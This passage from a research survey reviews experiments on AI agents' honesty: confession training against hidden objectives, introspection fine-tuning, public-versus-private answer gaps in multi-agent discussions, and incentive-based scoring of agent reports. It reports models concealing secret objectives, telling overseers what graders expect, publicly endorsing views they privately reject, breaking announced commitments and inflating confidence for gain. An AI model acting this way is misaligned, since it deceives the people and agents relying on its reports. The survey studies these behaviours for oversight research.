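In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on only 770 examples. In each, the model answered a school-level question correctly or incorrectly, then truthfully said whether its answer was right. They then gave both the original and the trained model a hidden objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the cost, and told it to keep this secret. The original model always denied having a hidden objective, while the trained model nearly always admitted it and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of the runs without one. The trained model remained just as capable of carrying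 out the objective. Its admissions described what the prompt had told it to do, whether or not it had succeeded.

So a little training on harmless mistakes led the model to disclose something quite different, its objective. But the objective was written in its prompt, so the model could report it from its context without needing to examine its activations.

### Fine-tuning on altered activations

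Researchers train that ability with examples made from the alterations in the introspection experiments. They know what they changed, so they can write the correct answer for each example.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report concepts injected into them. In half the detection examples, they injected a concept and the correct response named it. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the one they had injected. The rest contained either random noise or no injection, which taught the model when not to report a concept. They then tested the models on 121 concepts that hadn't appeared in training. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from detecting 7.9% of injections to 95.5%, and named the concept correctly 71.2% of the time. None of the seven models reported an injection when there wasn't one, but the weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected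 only 43.3% of injections.

The fine-tuned version of Qwen that got all 200 of Ferrara's test runs right had learned in a similar way. It was tested on directions absent from its training, and its d′ was 5.15, the highest possible score for that many runs if a perfect result is counted as half a miss and half a false alarm. The result shows that a model can learn to make this report, but 200 runs are too few to distinguish a very good detector from a perfect one.

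The skill transfers better when a new alteration closely resembles those in training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used several other methods to extract concept directions from Gemma 2 9B's activations, then rescaled them to the same size. When the new direction was close to the one from the training method (a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more, where 1 means identical), the model detected 64% to 96% of injections. When the similarity was below 0.3, it detected at most 9%. The model had learned to recognise a family of directions, so a strong disturbance outside that family could go unreported.

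In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) used training examples with ten numbered sentences each. They injected a concept into one sentence, at a randomly chosen layer, and trained the model to give that sentence's number. They avoided yes-or-no questions because an injection can push a small model towards "yes" whatever the question.

Accuracy, averaged over many layers and strengths, rose from 9.6% (about chance) to 60.6% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. It rose less in larger models, from 14.4% to 34.7% with 3 billion parameters and from 16.8% to 28.3% with 8 billion. Training on random noise raised accuracy to only 14.9% in the smallest model and did not change it in the other two.

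To test transfer, Hahami and colleagues asked which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a question the models hadn't been trained on. Before training, the smallest model usually picked the weaker injection and was right 30.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The version of the training that worked best on this question raised that to 52.2%, and the version that had reached 60.6% on the original task raised it to 47.8%. At the best combination of layer and strengths, the trained model was always right, so some of what it learned had carried over. On average, though, the main effect of training was to remove a bias towards the wrong answer.

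Training of this kind can also damage the model. After learning to detect injections, Gemma 2 9B fell from 82.8% to 13.0% on a test of school mathematics. Qwen 2.5 32B's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%, even with nothing injected. Detecting an injection also did not protect the models from its effects. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected directions that pushed towards wrong answers, the trained models gave those answers more often than the originals did. An order agent with this training might correctly report that something had interfered with its activations and still send the payments agent a bad order.

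A more ambitious version trains a model to describe its own computation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to say what kind of text activates a given direction in their activations, how replacing certain activations would change their output, and whether removing part of the prompt would change their answer. Existing interpretability tools provided the correct answers for training. The removed part of the prompt could be a hint like those in Anthropic's experiment.

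Llama-3.1-8B generally described its own activations better than other models could, as measured by how well the descriptions predicted its activity. On full activations, a type not included in the training, the correlation between predicted and real activity was about 0.50 for the model's own descriptions and at most 0.34 for those of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. A close relative, Llama-3-8B, did about as well as the model itself. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, which a separate copy could also have. In all these tests, the trained model described the original model, whose weights stayed fixed, rather than itself as changed by training.

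### States that nobody can check

A trainer can only reward a report by comparing it with something else. Trainers compare a confession with the judge's assessment of the answer, and a report about an altered activation with the researcher's record of the alteration. A model could therefore learn to report what the grader would conclude instead of what is true. This earns the same reward as reporting the truth when the grader is right, and more when the grader is wrong.

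A reply to the post by Barak and colleagues applies this to confessions. Suppose an AI does something wrong that a human would struggle to notice, and then confesses only what a human would have written after seeing the obvious signs. If the AI reports that "this is fine", checking that report is as hard as checking the original work. The model needn't be scheming, since it may have just learned to produce the kind of assessment that people write.

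The condition for honest confessions can fail when a fault is subtle and its true explanation is complicated. If the judge accepts a denial 99% of the time but the true explanation only 95% of the time, training will favour the denial. Barak and colleagues' argument is strongest for blatant cheating, which is easy to demonstrate.

Training a model to say "I am confident" accurately poses a similar difficulty. A trainer can use a scoring rule to reward confidence that matches how often the model's orders turn out to be valid. But the model could score well by learning which kinds of order are usually valid, without using whatever will determine its next decision.

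A model may learn a general habit of accurate reporting from the cases that trainers can check. The best evidence is in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), in which Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Random numbers set how much each character cared about five features of the options. Macbeth, for instance, was choosing between flats, and one of the features was ceiling height. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the numbers. When asked in a fresh context how heavily they weighed each feature, they gave figures that correlated with the weights implied by their choices, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models couldn't have worked out these answers from common sense, because the numbers were random, and before this training their answers showed almost no correlation.

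Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters. For the other half, the correlations between reported and actual weights rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports about new characters, for whom the researchers had planted no preferences and the models relied on their own assumptions. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

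This is real generalisation, but only to a similar task, in which the models still had to report weights for a choice between two options. Common sense could also have guided both the choices and the reports for the new characters, though that wouldn't explain why training improved the match between them. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models looked inward. Training a model to have a preference may also train it to describe that preference correctly, through a separate mechanism.

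Other results suggest that accuracy in one task may not extend to others. Rubin and colleagues warn that a model that can locate an altered sentence may still be unable to explain its reasoning or say how reliable its answer is. They also cite October 2026 work by Tang and colleagues, in which accurate reports of an internal signal could depend on other information that merely correlated with it. Training on cases where the researchers had intervened on the signal reduced this dependence, which is evidence for using planted states rather than ordinary examples for training.

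*Don't Ask* (2026) found a related problem when models rated their own states with a number. Steering the activations along an emotional direction changed the rating as expected, so the rating depended on internal states. But it wasn't specific to the state being rated, and larger models did no better. A sender's confidence rating could likewise fall because of an internal change unrelated to the order.

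A model can evidently report accurately on things outside its training, but the experiments on transfer can't show whether it does so for a state that nobody can check. Better design can't remove this limit, because researchers need to know the state to score the report. They could score the reports of untrained preferences because they could work out the preferences from the model's choices, and the admissions of hidden objectives because they had written the objectives.

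*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes getting around this by examining how a model produces a report instead of whether the report is true. In models that reported their preferences accurately, the preferences were represented in the same place as the apparent machinery for reporting them. Finding the same pattern for states that nobody can check would be some reason to trust reports of those states. So far the evidence comes from simple preferences in one family of models. The method also distinguishes between groups of models, not individual ones, so the payments agent couldn't yet use it to check whether this order agent's "I am confident" depends on the state it describes.

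## Differences between what agents say to a group and what they answer in private

An agent's answer can depend on who will read it. Researchers test this by asking an agent for two answers given the same conversation history. They post one to the group and record the other, the private answer, without showing it to any agent. Psychologists have compared people's public and private answers since the 1950s to distinguish those who only go along with a group from those the group has persuaded.

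The difference between group and private answers matters to the payments agent because it may see only the group conversation. Suppose several agents discuss a refund and the order agent raises no objection, but would have called the refund invalid in a private call. Its silence in the group is then weak evidence that the refund is valid.

### False answers that agents adopt but rarely endorse

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents running on the same model discuss one factual question in a chatroom for 16 rounds. In some conversations, one or three of the agents were attackers, instructed to argue for the same false answer whenever the topic came up. The rest had ordinary personas, such as teacher or librarian, and were not warned about the attackers. Each agent spoke once per round and could read the previous five rounds. After every round, Huang and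 colleagues asked each ordinary agent the question in a separate call. A language model then judged whether this private answer was true or matched the attackers' answer, and whether the agent's chat message endorsed, rejected, hedged on or ignored the false claim.

The experiment used six models and 143 questions from three datasets, chosen so that models almost never gave the false answer unprompted. In private, 0.6% of the ordinary agents gave the false answer at the end when there was no attacker, compared with 44.8% when there was one attacker and 60.5% when there were three. The other ordinary agents offered little protection. In a smaller comparison, 45.6% of agents alone with one attacker ended on the false answer, against 39.3% of those with eight other ordinary agents in the group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

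Huang and colleagues compared agents' private answers with what they said in the group chat on turns after an attacker had spoken. With three attackers, agents gave the false answer in private on 51.6% of these turns but publicly endorsed it on only 19.7%. When an agent's private answer was false, it endorsed that answer publicly 34.3% of the time. From these averages, a receiver reading the chat can estimate that an agent's private answer is false about 90% of the time if it endorses the false answer and about 42% of the time if it doesn't.

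Grace, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was in a chat with three attackers who argued that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies. He was born in Amsterdam. Before the second round, Grace answered in private, "Based on the discussion, Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies." In the chat, it then seemed undecided. It remarked on how many of the group had come across Amsterdam, thanked two of the attackers for their confidence in Orchies, and asked what might explain the discrepancy. After the round, its private answer was again Orchies, "despite many sources incorrectly stating Amsterdam".

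The phrase "Based on the discussion" suggests that Grace may have been summarising the chat, since the private prompt told agents to draw on both their own knowledge and the group's discussion. Huang and colleagues therefore went back to the saved conversations and asked a sample of the agents for the answer they themselves believed. The agents kept 86.4% of their false answers and returned to the true answer in 9.1% of cases. They could also distinguish their own answer from the group's, since in 13.7% of cases where an agent said that the group had settled on the false answer, it gave the true one as its own.

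In 87.7% of the turns with a false private answer, the agent had already given that answer before the round began. So although Huang and colleagues took the private answer after the round, agents changing their answers after speaking doesn't explain the result either.

These results don't show that the agents were hiding something. Three attackers repeated the claim in every round, so an agent that accepted it had little reason to say it again. In 36.6% of the turns with a false private answer, the agent ignored the claim. The 28.6% in which it hedged on the claim or rejected it are stronger evidence of a gap between public and private answers. Huang and colleagues warn that the judge could have missed implicit endorsements, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

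Agents with the true answer also often took no position on the false claim. They rejected it in 61.9% of their turns and endorsed it in 2.3%.

### Agreement that disappears off the record

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, studied conversations in which an agent could lose something by disagreeing. In each conversation, two agents discussed for five rounds whether to submit a scientific manuscript, promote a candidate, or endorse a climate bill. Each turn, an agent gave a public response and an off-the-record one, which the prompt described as confidential. Both responses had to begin with one of two labels, such as PROMOTE or DO NOT PROMOTE, so the stances were easy to compare.

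The researchers put pressure on one of the two agents by changing its background. In the promotion scenario, a mid-level manager and a senior leader discuss the leader's preferred candidate. In one version the leader had once secured the manager's promotion, and in another the leader would soon help decide the manager's next one. Nothing in the prompt told the manager to agree. Two other versions added background that supported the position the agent's role already favoured, to check that extra detail alone did not make the group and private answers differ. Ten models ran three scenarios in five versions, with five repeats of each, for a total of 750 runs.

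Without added background, the targeted agent's public and private stances differed on 2.8% of turns. When disagreement was costly or agreement advantageous, they differed on 39.9%, and when the background supported its role, on 0.5%. The average hides very large differences between models:

| Model | No added background | Past favour or reward | Future dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
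| Grok 4 | 0.0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GLM-5 | 5.4% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.0% | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.4% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

A model whose public and private answers rarely differ may still have given in to the pressure. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's public and private stances never differed under future dependence, but it sided with the other agent on a third of turns in both. Without the added background, it sided with the other agent on about 12% of turns in public and 11% in private. The pressure seems to have shifted both answers together, which comparing them can't detect.

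In one run of the promotion scenario, the same model opposed the promotion both publicly and privately in the first round. From the second round on, it publicly supported the candidate, as if the senior leader's agent had persuaded it, but it continued to oppose the promotion in private. By the end, it explained privately that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence".

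### Why the two studies find opposite patterns

Huang and colleagues' agents often adopted an answer in private without endorsing it to the group. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues often saw the reverse, with agents endorsing positions they didn't hold in private. The results are compatible because the experiments put different kinds of pressure on the agents.

Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people treat what others say as evidence, from normative influence, where they conform to avoid the consequences of standing out. Huang and colleagues' attackers mostly used informational influence. They kept asserting an answer to a factual question, and an agent that disagreed lost nothing. If several participants confidently name the same city, an unsure agent has some reason to change its answer and no particular reason to announce the change. In the promotion scenario, the manager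 learns that the leader once helped it. That is a reason to vote differently, but it isn't evidence about the candidate, so it gives the manager no reason to change its assessment.

The form of the answers pushed the results in the same directions. In the chatroom, agents could ask a question or change the subject, so they could adopt the false answer without endorsing it. In the promotion scenario, agents had to choose a label every time and could not hedge on the decision itself. The private prompts also differed. Huang and colleagues told the agent to take the discussion into account and did not mention confidentiality, while Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues stressed that the other participant would never see the response, which comes close to inviting a different answer.

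Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, treat withholding dissent and internalising a stated answer as separate behaviours, each with its own rate. In their model, discussion can overturn a wrong initial majority only if the withholding rate *c* is below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here γ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves towards the right answer, and *a* is the rate at which they internalise an answer somebody has stated. The withholding rate must stay below a limit, which is higher when agents are harder to persuade. With γ at 0.1, for example, the limit is 0.25 when *a* is 0.3 and 0.5 when *a* is 0.1.

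Penalties for disagreement mainly raise *c*, and repeated assertion mainly works through *a*, although agents in the chatroom also withheld a lot of dissent. Mansuri and colleagues found that telling agents not to withhold dissent made discussion more useful. Turning off the models' reasoning also helped, because reasoning made them more likely to internalise an answer and less likely to reconsider it.

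Differences between models may also contribute, since only GPT-OSS-120B appears in both experiments. It ended up with the false answer more often than any other model in Huang and colleagues' chatroom, but was among the models whose public and private stances differed least in Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' scenarios. So a model that is easily persuaded by false assertions does not necessarily say different things to different audiences. A direct test would add a downside to disagreeing in the factual chatroom while keeping the model and both prompts the same, which neither study did.

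### Misjudging what the other agents think

The payments agent and the agents in the discussion also have to judge what the others think. If each of them mistakes polite or vague comments for support, a group can approve something that most of its members would have rejected on their own.

*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 480 cases to test this. In one, a bank must decide whether to allow a $5 million transfer that passes through several anonymous digital wallets. The right decision is to send it for further review. Four agents running on the same model first decide alone whether to proceed, block or review. Each then sees comments attributed to the others that lean towards a wrong decision without stating it, such as that the client has "checked the boxes" on paperwork. Each agent then decides again in public and estimates what the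 others privately think.

Across nine models, these estimates differed from the majority of the other agents' recorded private answers 56% to 77% of the time. Public decisions were 13 to 48 percentage points less accurate than private ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had the largest drop, from 77.0% correct to 29.2%. In 47.3% of its cases, at least three of the four agents answered correctly alone, but at most one was still correct after reading the comments.

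The researchers wrote the comments to point away from the right decision and told agents to base their estimates only on those comments. An agent could therefore read the comments sensibly and still be wrong about its peers, whose actual decisions had no effect on the comments. The experiment shows that agents will infer private views from weak public hints, but its error rates don't measure how often comments written by agents would mislead other agents.

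Showing the agents one another's recorded private decisions, without telling them the right answer, often restored their accuracy. Qwen-2.5-7B returned to 77.1%. Depending on the model, between 62.3% and 100% of the agents that had been right alone but wrong after the comments recovered. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception in overall accuracy, which started at 72.8%, fell to 59.8% in public, and fell further to 56.1% after the disclosure.

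The agents may have recovered because they now understood what their peers thought, or they may have just copied their peers' decisions, most of which were right. Accuracy after the disclosure didn't exceed the original private accuracy by more than 0.6 percentage points in any model, as we would expect if agents mainly returned to the group's earlier answers, including its mistakes. Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate these explanations.

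It also can't show whether the comments persuaded the agents or only changed what they said publicly, because the agents made their private decisions before seeing any comments. Distinguishing the two would require a second private decision afterwards, as in Huang and colleagues' design.

### From a private answer to a belief

When an agent supports a promotion in public and opposes it off the record, Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the private response as a second output, produced for a different audience. They claim only that the agent's answers change with the audience, not that the private answer is what it really believes.

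Some of their own examples support this caution, because pressure evidently can affect private answers too. In one run, Grok 4 stressed formal criteria in public but said off the record that "privately I support the promotion out of gratitude" to the senior leader. Similarly, across DeepSeek V3.2's runs, when its future depended on the other participant, it took that participant's side on 10.7% of turns in public and 26.7% off the record.

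An agent may also be repeating its instructions. The manager's role description said the manager was inclined to delay the promotion, so the agent's private opposition could restate the prompt. In one version of the climate scenario, the prompt gave the agent an example of the behaviour being measured, in which its organisation had doubted a plan privately, supported it publicly and later received funding. The manuscript scenario is better evidence because its role description gave reasons for both speed and caution without favouring either decision. It produced the largest differences between public and private stances of the three scenarios, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

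The problem is clearest in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026). In each simulation, 16 of the 20 agents received a prompt that gave them a private objection to a policy and the goal of fitting in. Before any discussion, YS asked them what they truly thought, to confirm that they had kept the assigned view. In the discussion, 64% to 94% of the dissenting agents, depending on the model, made neutral or supportive comments. Conformity was still 52% to 92% after YS removed the goal of fitting in and the suggestion that others supported the policy. This shows that models will readily keep an assigned view out of a discussion, but their private answers are poor evidence of what they believe, because YS assigned the views.

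Private answers would be better evidence of what an agent believes if they stayed the same when the question was reworded, since an answer that changes with the wording probably reflects the question more than the agent. Huang and colleagues' results are mixed. Asking for the agent's own view barely changed the share of false answers from GPT-OSS-120B (74.0% to 71.2%), but reduced Gemma 4's from 69.8% to 54.8%. Even stable answers wouldn't be enough to establish belief, because an agent that repeats its instructions will also be consistent.

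The private answer should also predict what the agent does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when a model contradicts itself and takes no actions, it is unclear which of its statements should count as its belief. Actions give researchers more evidence. Suppose the order agent calls an order valid in the group and doubtful in private. Researchers could give it the same order in a separate call and let it either ship or hold the parcel. If, over many orders, its private answers predicted these choices better than its public ones did, researchers would have more reason to treat the private answers as its beliefs.

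Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, carried out a broader version of this test, though without varying the audience. They gave models cases with an unknown fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and asked for 16 different responses to each. Some asked for the probability of the disease, and others for decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at given odds. Smolin and Wilder then used some of the responses to estimate a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's apparent degree of belief, and tried to predict the rest from it. For a yes-or-no decision, they used

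logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The values of α and β belong to the question and stay the same for every patient, so only *z* can explain why the model treats two patients differently. If a model had no consistent view of each patient, one number would predict its responses badly.

For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. The probabilities models stated when asked were fairly good measures of *z*, especially in the strongest models. This is some reason to take a strong model's direct private answer seriously, but it doesn't show that the model would give the same answer to a different audience. To find out, researchers would have to include public and off-the-record questions among the 16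 and check whether the same *z* predicts the answers to both.

An agent's actions depend on what it wants as well as what it believes. The manager might vote publicly for the candidate because it believes the candidate is ready, or because it wants to please the leader despite believing otherwise. The test by Yamin and colleagues, which compares stated probabilities with decisions, avoids assuming what the model wants, but it needs cases whose true outcome the researcher knows. It would work for a question about a painter's birthplace but not for the promotion, since Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues deliberately chose decisions with no objectively correct answer. Probing the agent's activations is another way to infer what it believes.

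Even a private answer that passed such tests would not show whose belief it was. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the underlying model, the model in a particular conversation, and the persona it has adopted. Only 0.2% of Huang and colleagues' agents gave the false answer before the discussions began, so it would be odd to say that the model behind Grace believed in Orchies all along. At most, Grace believed it while that chat was in its context. This is also the belief that matters to the payments agent, because the agent in that conversation is the one that will act.

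A protocol could collect private answers and pass them on, but agents that know about this might change what they say. Collecting the answers secretly would avoid the problem only until an agent found out. Sheshanarayana and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, preserving each agent's judgment from before the discussion. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, this would have kept out almost all the false answers, but also anything useful the agents learned from one another. It wouldn't help with an agent that has a reason to mislead from the start, since that agent can easily distort its first answer too.

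## What a sender with its own interests can credibly say

An order agent that earns credit for satisfied customers has a reason to slant its reports in their favour. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much a receiver, here the payments agent, can still learn from a sender it knows has such an incentive. Their answers depend on what the receiver can check and how much a false report would harm the sender.

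### Messages that cost nothing

Cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, doesn't bind the sender, and contains nothing the receiver can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information it can carry. In the standard example, the sender sees a number ω, the state, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Let ω be the share of the price that a customer with a damaged parcel is due back. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an action *a*, the share to refund. Their payoffs are:

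receiver: −(a − ω)²
sender: −(a − ω − b)²

The payments agent does best by refunding exactly ω, while the order agent wants it to refund ω + *b*, where *b* is the sender's bias.

Even a small bias *b* prevents the order agent from credibly reporting exact figures. If the payments agent took every figure at face value, the order agent would add *b* to each one. If the payments agent then subtracted *b* to correct for this, the order agent would add 2*b*, and so on.

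Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose the order agent reports only which interval ω lies in, and the payments agent refunds the midpoint, its best guess. Take a case exactly at *t*, the boundary between an interval from *s* to *t* and one from *t* to *u*. The order agent must be indifferent between the two messages there, or it would use one of them for cases on the wrong side of the boundary. Its preferred refund, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

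t + b = ½ × [(s + t)/2 + (t + u)/2]

This rearranges to u − t = (t − s) + 4b, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b.

With b = 1/20, each interval is 0.2 longer than the last. Three intervals have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 0.2 and ℓ + 0.4, which add up to 1 if ℓ is about 0.133. The cut-offs are then at about 0.133 and 0.467, and the payments agent refunds about 7%, 30% or 73%. A fourth interval won't fit, because the lengths would add up to 4ℓ + 1.2, which is more than 1. However much detail the order agent gives about the damage, the payments agent learns only whether it is "low", "medium" or "high".

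More bias makes the messages coarser. A bias of 0.01 allows seven, a bias of 0.12 allows two, and from 0.25 upwards no message carries any information. These numbers are upper limits, since there is always another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores everything. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

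The order agent loses from this too. With three intervals, its average loss is about 0.018. If it always told the truth and the payments agent believed it, its loss would be only b², or 0.0025. It would therefore gain by committing to honesty before it sees the parcel, but once it has seen the parcel, it gains by exaggerating, and the payments agent knows that.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models play the sender. The models reported ω + b, the state plus their bias, even though the theory rules this out. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of ω + b, and telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to past messages and states, so it learned to subtract the bias.

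Some of the models could be strategically vague when prompted. When told how many intervals the theory allows, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, while the four models without extended reasoning almost never did. But the hint usually left the sender worse off, because vagueness doesn't help against a receiver that has already learned to correct for exaggeration. So the experiment can't show whether these models would stay informative where vagueness would benefit them. A payments agent could make the same correction if it had enough past reports with known outcomes, but a change in the order agent's instructions could change *b* without warning.

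Cheap talk is more useful when interests overlap. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play repeated two-player games, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. With messages, the rate at which players changed their action between rounds fell from 63.8% to 18.9%, and players cooperated more and earned more. Most of the drop came from two models that switched in nearly every round when playing without messages. The study measured whether players repeated their actions, so it doesn't show whether the messages described their plans accurately.

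*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) told models what they and the other players had publicly announced in a one-shot game, then asked for their private choices. Nine models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when the gain would harm the group. In most cases, the model's written reasoning didn't acknowledge that it was breaking a promise.

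These figures are weaker evidence of insincerity than they seem. The researchers wrote the announcements, so the model wasn't breaking its own promises, and the prompt told it to maximise its payout. The figures do show that an announcement that nothing enforces is a poor guide to what a model will do next.

### Evidence that a sender can withhold

Now suppose the order agent has a photo of the parcel, which it can hold back but can't fake. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this kind of situation in 1981. In their models, agents "can withhold information but not lie" (*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*). They can still be vague, because a sender may name any set of possibilities that contains the truth (*Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, 2025).

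Assume that the order agent always prefers a larger refund, and that the payments agent knows the photo exists. If order agents never showed their photos, the payments agent would refund the average, 50%. Every agent whose photo justifies more than 50% would then do better to show it. Silence would now mean that the photo justifies between 0 and 50%, so the payments agent would refund 25%. That gives agents whose photos justify more than 25% a reason to show them, and the same reasoning repeats at each lower level. This process, called unravelling, stops only when silence means the worst possible case, so the payments agent learns what refund each photo justifies without having to trust the order agent.

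According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure remains an equilibrium even if disclosing has a cost, as long as that cost is never more than the worst information is worth. In the photo example, the worst case is worth nothing, so even a small cost would stop some agents from disclosing.

Unravelling also fails if the sender may have no evidence at all, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose a photo is missing with probability *p*, for reasons unrelated to the damage, and the order agent can't prove that it is missing. Agents with photos below some cut-off *x* can then stay silent and pass for agents without one. The payments agent refunds the average over both groups, and at the cut-off an agent must do equally well by showing its photo:

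x = [p × ½ + (1 − p) × x × x/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × x]

The solution is x = √p ÷ (1 + √p). If a quarter of photos are missing, every agent whose photo justifies less than a third of the price stays silent. Honest agents with no photo also get only a third of the price, although the average customer is due half. Even if only 1% of photos are missing, agents in the worst 9% of cases can still stay silent.

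Agents may lack evidence for many innocent reasons. A tool may time out, or an old log may have dropped out of the context. Requiring a log with every order would remove missing evidence as an excuse, provided the logging is reliable and the log is hard to forge.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested language models in a mixture of these situations. A sender described a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. The receiver could check half of the attributes, at a cost and within a budget, and then had to estimate them all. For one pair of models, the paper also varied what the receiver could check. With no checks, the sender fabricated and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of anything the sender disclosed, fabrication nearly vanished, but the sender left out more of the unfavourable facts. The receiver's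 estimates were most accurate under this last rule and least accurate with no checks.

The receivers didn't treat silence as the theory predicts. In the larger version of the game, where senders left out at least half of the information by weight, three of the five receivers guessed, on average, that the missing attributes were at about their usual level. This may be less naive than it looks, because senders in the main game paid for every claim they made. They could have stayed silent to avoid paying as well as to hide bad news, which weakens the argument for unravelling there.

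### Scoring a report against the outcome

A photo cannot show how confident the order agent is. But if the order agent states its confidence as a probability, the payments agent can compare that number with what later happens and reward the order agent using a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, the order agent expects the highest reward when it reports its true confidence.

The best-known one is quadratic. The agent reports a probability *r* that the order is valid. The outcome *y* is 1 if the order proves valid and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is 1 − (r − y)². If the agent's true probability is *p*, its expected score is:

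1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r = p. An agent that believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.79 if it reports 0.7, and 0.75 if it reports 0.9. If the score were 1 − |r − y|, without the square, an agent that believed 0.7 would do best to report 1.

The scoring rule requires somebody to observe the outcome. If the payments agent rejects every order that comes with low confidence, it may never find out which of those orders were valid, and then it can't score the reports. The score must also influence what the reporting agent says, and no other consequence of the report can do so. The score might influence a language-model agent because its prompt tells it to aim for a good score, or because training used the score as a reward. If the score only changes a fee that the agent's operator pays, it may have no effect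 on the agent's computation.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent that also gains from the decision can benefit from overstating its confidence. Suppose the payments agent accepts any order with a stated confidence of at least 0.80, and the order agent believes 0.75. By overstating by 0.05, the order agent expects to lose 0.05², or 0.0025 points, from its score. If acceptance is worth more to it than that, it gains by exaggerating. Weighting the score more heavily increases the loss, but an agent close enough to the cut-off still gains by crossing it.

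In one experiment, six agents competed for two places, which went to those that stated the highest confidence. Agents that gained from being selected stated confidence 0.218 higher on average than when they were asked neutrally. Adding a quadratic score reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents that could cross the cut-off by exaggerating still did so.

Zhou and colleagues' main remedy is to cancel out the benefit of being selected, so that an agent's payoff depends only on its score. Among agents given a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report, this compensation cut the share crossing the cut-off from 75.3% to about 2%. An extra charge for displacing other agents reduced it to 0.8%. The method works only if the platform knows what selection is worth to each agent. The study also measured exaggeration against a confidence recorded before the incentives applied,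 and that confidence is itself only an answer the model gave.

A score can also cover some statements about an agent's reasons. Suppose the order agent reports that Alice's approval mattered a lot to its decision and the customer's angry tone didn't matter at all. The payments agent's operator could rerun the order agent with a calmer customer and see whether the decision changes. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) score such reports with the quadratic rule, comparing each factor's stated importance with how often changing that factor changes the answer.

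Checking mainly the factors that an agent calls important saves money on reruns, but it undermines the incentive to report honestly. Each check uses only a few reruns, so its result is noisy and even an honest report loses points on average. An agent can avoid the checks, and so the loss, by calling every factor unimportant. In a simulation, a perfectly calculating agent reported 36.9% of factors as having no influence when they had some. Assigning 10% of the checks regardless of what the agent reported brought truthful reporting back to about 98%.

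Language models followed these incentives almost perfectly when they saw a table of payoffs, but much less closely when they had only a description of the rules. For now, a rule may therefore have little effect, good or bad, unless someone spells out the payoffs or trains models on them.

### Penalties and the chance of detection

Punishing false claims is simpler than scoring probabilities. If a lie gains the sender V, the receiver detects it with probability *p*, and detection brings a penalty L, then lying doesn't pay when

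p × L > V

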